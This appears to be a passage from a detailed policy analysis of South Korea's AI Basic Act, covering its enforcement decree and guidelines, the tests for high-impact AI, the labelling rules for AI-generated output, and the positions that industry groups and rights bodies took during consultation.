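There was no known fine or investigation under the Act by early December 2026, and MSIT does not appear to have announced whether the deferral will continue after January 2027. The ministry promised "at least" a year, so enforcement does not have to resume on 22 January. None of the nine amendment bills that 안 described in August would extend the deferral, but MSIT could extend it without a new law by leaving it in place.

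The rules are still changing. In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws, including the AI Basic Act, before writing new ones (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026). MSIT is also revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest (Seoul Shinmun, *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화*, 2026). If MSIT ended the grace period on the first possible day, it might have to enforce the duties on high-impact AI under guidelines it was about to replace.

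That is a reason to wait on high-impact AI, but not on the notice duty, which most companies can meet without new guidelines. MSIT could end the deferral in stages, starting with the notice duty. In September 2025 it was already considering different periods for different industries and company sizes.

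## Did the decree and guidelines settle what counts as high-impact AI and what must be labelled?

The decree and guidelines settled most questions about how to label AI output but left companies unsure which systems are high-impact. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, wrote in 2026 that they "go a long way" in clarifying a statute that offers little detail. That is a fair description of the labelling rules, but on high-impact AI, companies got a list of factors and a way to ask MSIT whether a system qualifies, without a clear threshold.

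### The test for high-impact AI

To count as high-impact, an AI system must still be used in a field the Act lists and have a significant potential impact. The decree adds factors for MSIT to weigh when a company asks whether its system qualifies. According to CCIA's summary of the September 2025 draft, these included the field of use, the severity and frequency of the risks, the company's own review and an expert committee's opinion. A company can tell from the list what evidence to collect, but not how much risk counts as significant.

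Hiring, for example, is a listed field. A tool that books interview rooms hardly affects anyone's rights, but one that rejects applicants without human review clearly does. Tools that score applicants for a recruiter to consider are harder to classify. Kang Ji-won, the lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that having a human make the final decision does not settle such cases, according to ZDNet Korea. Someone still has to work out how much the score influenced the result.

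Kang also found it unclear how far the listed fields extend. The Act mentions loan assessments and hiring, but it is uncertain whether it also covers insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions after hiring. Kang wanted a clearer boundary, not for all of these uses to be classified as high-impact.

Kang's most troubling example was a bank that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. The bank provides customers with loans and keeps the AI in-house, so it could argue that it does not "provide" AI and is therefore not an AI business operator. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, which would make the result harder to challenge. The bank could also cite the decree's exemption from the notice and labelling duties for AI that an operator uses solely for internal business.

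The bank's argument may well fail. Shin & Kim treat a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening as an operator of high-impact AI. Kang did not endorse the bank's reading either, and wanted the rules to exclude it.

### Asking MSIT for an answer

After its own review, an operator can send MSIT a request with supporting documents, such as a service overview. Under the September draft, MSIT had 30 days to reply and could take another 30 for a complex case. An operator that disagreed had 10 days to ask for a second check, and MSIT then had to consult the expert committee and reply within 30 days. The November draft kept a 30-day procedure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*.

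CCIA objected that the process could take up to 90 days. It proposed that MSIT either create a fast track of perhaps 15 days for systems that were clearly not high-impact, or protect companies that made a reasonable judgment and launched their product while waiting for the reply. There is no sign that the final decree includes either.

The missing protection matters less because a corrective order has to come before any fine, so a company that misjudged its system would have a chance to comply. The company might still have to withdraw or redesign a product it had already launched.

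### What an operator of high-impact AI must do

Besides taking the safety measures in Article 34, an operator must publish the main points of its risk management and explanation plans, its measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system. Shin & Kim say the operator can post this information on its website or at its premises and leave out trade secrets.

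Operators still only have to try to carry out an impact assessment. Under the September draft, an assessment would cover whose rights the system might affect, which rights those are, the likely social and economic effects, and plans to prevent harm and remedy any losses. The Act encourages assessments by requiring public agencies to give priority consideration to products that have undergone one.

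A company that builds its service on another firm's AI may struggle to do all this, because the developer holds much of the necessary information. The developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. The National Human Rights Commission wanted cooperation to be a binding duty, and ten months later one of the country's main business lobbies wanted the same.

The detailed rules were also late. MSIT sought comments on a notice about high-impact operators' duties in March 2026 and on another about the safety of the most powerful AI in July. Neither was final by late October, according to the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). Operators had guidelines, but not the higher-ranking notices meant to set out how to comply.

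### Which output needs a label

The labelling rules depend mainly on whether the output leaves the service and whether people could mistake it for reality. Inside a service, the operator can mark the output itself or tell users on screen. When users can download or share the output, the operator must mark the output itself. Shin & Kim summarise the methods in MSIT's transparency guidelines roughly as follows.

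| Output | Inside the service | After download or sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A notice when a chat begins, or a logo that stays on screen | A line in the document's header, or file metadata |
| Ordinary images and video | A mark on the output or a notice on screen | A visible logo (for video, an opening notice also works), or an invisible mark |
| Ordinary audio | A spoken or written notice before use | A short announcement at the start, or an invisible mark |
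| Realistic images, audio and video | A label that users clearly recognise | A label that people can see or hear; for video, normally throughout the AI-generated part |

An invisible mark is one that software can read, such as a digital watermark or metadata. An operator that relies on one must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the output. For audio, a brief announcement at the start is enough, a much lighter requirement than the 10-second disclaimer KINA's chairman had warned about.

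The rules are stricter for realistic output. The guidelines do not allow an invisible mark alone unless the work is artistic or creative. For such work, the operator may use an invisible mark or show the label at a different time from the main content. The decree is looser because it allows labels that users can easily check with software, so a company could argue that an invisible mark and a simple checking tool are enough even for a realistic video. MSIT's stricter reading fits the Act better, since Article 31 requires that users clearly recognise what they are seeing.

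The decree exempts operators from some or all of the notice and labelling duties when the use of AI is obvious, when the AI is used only for internal business, or when MSIT adds an exception by notice. Jeong Ju-yeon (2026), in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper for the support group Startup Alliance, reported that companies could find few concrete examples of how these exemptions apply. Jeong warned that cautious companies would therefore label too much, and that users who see labels everywhere may stop noticing them on dangerous fakes.

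The biggest gap in the labelling rules is their treatment of minor editing. European law exempts AI that assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the material. The Korean decree lists no such exemption, so it is unclear whether a photographer's tool that blurs a number plate produces "AI-generated" output. Jeong raised similar doubts about speech transcription, machine translation and software that reads books aloud to blind people.

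### The film producer and the missing mark

In April 2025, a start-up representative described to MSIT a case in which an AI video-editing company supplies a film producer, who then removes the AI mark. The representative feared that the editing company would be fully liable while the producer had no duty to the audience, according to The Asia Business Daily. Start-ups wanted the decree to put the labelling duty on the service provider closest to the final viewer.

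MSIT's guidelines cover a very similar case, software that makes actors look younger. The company that develops the technology and the company that offers it to film-makers as a service are both operators with transparency duties. The producer is only a user and has no such duty, and neither does the streaming platform that shows the finished film.

The editing company must therefore tell the producer that its service uses generative AI, and mark the video it hands over. If the AI-made scenes look real, the company would normally have to show a logo throughout them. But a feature film should usually qualify as creative work, so an invisible mark or a label in the credits would probably be enough.

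If the producer then removes the mark, probably nobody has broken the Act. Shin & Kim note that there is no legal basis for penalising a user who removes it. The editing company has met its duty, and no known rule makes it responsible for a customer's later changes. Jeong was still asking in April 2026 whether an operator's responsibility ends when it first supplies the output, which suggests that MSIT had not said so explicitly. The start-up's fear of full liability was probably exaggerated, but it was right to complain that the audience may never learn that AI made the scenes.

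If the producer offered viewers its own AI service, such as an app for talking to a character from the film, it would become an operator and would have to tell them that they were talking to AI.

### From the November draft to the final text

MSIT closed the comment period on 22 December 2025. Two days later it named five issues that had drawn many comments and said it would finalise the decree with only "minor amendments", according to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025). MSIT also promised to reflect as many of the main points as possible in later notices and guidelines.

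Trade groups and rights bodies took opposing positions in their comments. BSA (2025), a software trade body whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, submitted its comments on the last day. CCIA had already responded to the September draft. The National Human Rights Commission issued its opinion on 21 December. Eight days later, the Korea CSO Joint Statement, from a group of unions, consumer bodies and digital-rights organisations, summarised and endorsed that opinion.

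| Issue MSIT named | What commenters wanted | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Types of operator | CCIA: clearer separation of developers' and deployers' duties | Both are operators; their roles still overlap |
| Transparency | BSA: no extra notice with an invisible mark | Extra notice kept |
| Safety of the most powerful AI | BSA and CCIA: no threshold based on computing power; Commission: a lower one | Threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training kept |
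| Confirming high-impact status | CCIA: a fast track or protection while waiting | Request procedure kept; neither addition known |
| High-impact operators' duties | CCIA: little or no compulsory publication; Commission: keep documents for ten years | Publication and five-year period kept |

The largest known change to the labelling rules came before this consultation. The September draft let operators choose freely between a label for people and one for machines. The November draft added the requirement to tell users at least once when the mark is invisible. BSA asked MSIT to restore the September wording, arguing that the extra notice was redundant, conflicted with the draft guidelines and discouraged companies from adopting C2PA, an international standard that records a file's origin in its metadata.

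BSA had a point about whom the notice helps. Someone who asks a program for a picture already knows that AI made it, and people who later see the picture online will not see the notice that appeared when it was downloaded. But if the picture carries only an invisible mark, those people still will not know that AI made it unless they or their software check for the mark.

MSIT kept the extra notice, but the final paragraph, which Jeong quotes, drops a clause from the November version. That clause exempted operators from the general labelling rule if they had already given the clear label for realistic output. MSIT may have moved the exemption elsewhere. In practice, one visible label can probably satisfy both rules.

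BSA and CCIA both wanted to move duties away from companies that supply AI to other businesses, as many of their members do, but they disagreed about who should take them on. CCIA wanted deployers to handle notices and labels. BSA wanted whoever publishes or distributes realistic AI content to disclose it, which in the April example could have meant the film producer. BSA also asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36 themselves, while CCIA asked only for a pause in enforcement.

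CCIA and BSA also disagreed about a clause that treated a deployer as having met its high-impact duties if the developer had already taken some or all of the main measures and the deployer had not significantly changed the system. CCIA's proposed text kept the clause. BSA wanted MSIT to delete it, partly because only the deployer can supervise a system where people use it. Deleting the clause would have protected the public better than the draft did.

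The Commission mainly objected that the draft protected too few people. It wanted the decree to name more high-impact fields, including at least emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and to protect "affected persons" such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants. These people often don't deal with the AI directly. For example, a hospital may use a diagnostic system, but the patient suffers if the system is wrong. Park likewise objects that MSIT's rules shifted protection from affected people to users, including business customers.

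The Commission and BSA also wanted opposite changes to the rules on investigations. BSA wanted MSIT to have reasonable grounds before opening one and a court's permission before entering a company's premises. The Commission wanted to delete the draft's exceptions to investigations because the Act had not authorised the government to create them.

Neither side got much of what it asked for. The signatories of the joint statement doubted that MSIT would seriously consider their views, and inferred that its explanatory session on 24 December was mainly for industry. They had no record of the session to prove this. But MSIT announced only two days after the deadline that its changes would be minor, which left little time to reconsider the draft's basic choices.

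### What 2026 has shown

The Electronic Times reported in September 2026 that 71 percent of companies' online enquiries to the support desk were about transparency or high-impact status, the two subjects that the decree and guidelines were supposed to clarify.

The figures cannot show how many companies were confused, because one company can ask several times and others may ask their lawyers instead. They also do not show whether the desk's answers solved the problem or how many operators comply. Labelling may attract more questions simply because it affects more companies. A rejected loan applicant who does not know that AI was involved is also unlikely to contact a support desk for businesses.

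Companies told the desk's staff or reporters that the extra notice made invisible marks impractical, much as BSA had predicted. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people could reasonably disagree about what a "significant" impact is, and that the government should clarify it in binding legislation, not a notice. More examples in the guidelines would help companies with ordinary cases, but could not provide the certainty of binding legislation.

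Large companies had similar concerns. In October 2026 the Korea Economic Association (한경협), the successor to the Federation of Korean Industries, sent MSIT 19 proposed changes. The Busan Ilbo describes several:

- **In-house AI:** The association wanted lighter treatment for internal systems that are not high-impact, including those that affiliated companies share. This would leave Kang's loan-screening bank within reach of the rules.
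- **Changed uses:** If a company turns a general office tool into high-impact AI, that company should manage the risks, not the original developer.
- **Generative AI:** The Act defines it as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data. The association feared that this could include systems that only predict a score or probability, and wanted to limit the term to AI meant for making content such as text, pictures and video.
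- **Drug research:** The guidelines exclude research tools from the high-impact duties, but drug companies could not tell whether this covered AI that searches for new medicines or predicts toxicity.
- **Information from developers:** Developers should have to give deployers their risk management, explanation and user protection plans, in place of publishing them.

The last proposal, like the Human Rights Commission's earlier request, would have required developers to help deployers, but the association would have dropped public disclosure in exchange. This duty is one of the easier changes to justify, because a deployer cannot explain a system it does not understand.

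Lawmakers have concentrated on labelling. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would split the labelling duty. Another bill, which Shin & Kim described in February 2026, would amend the law on information networks to require people who post AI-generated content to label it. That could apply to a film producer who puts the finished film online, though perhaps not to one who only shows it in cinemas.
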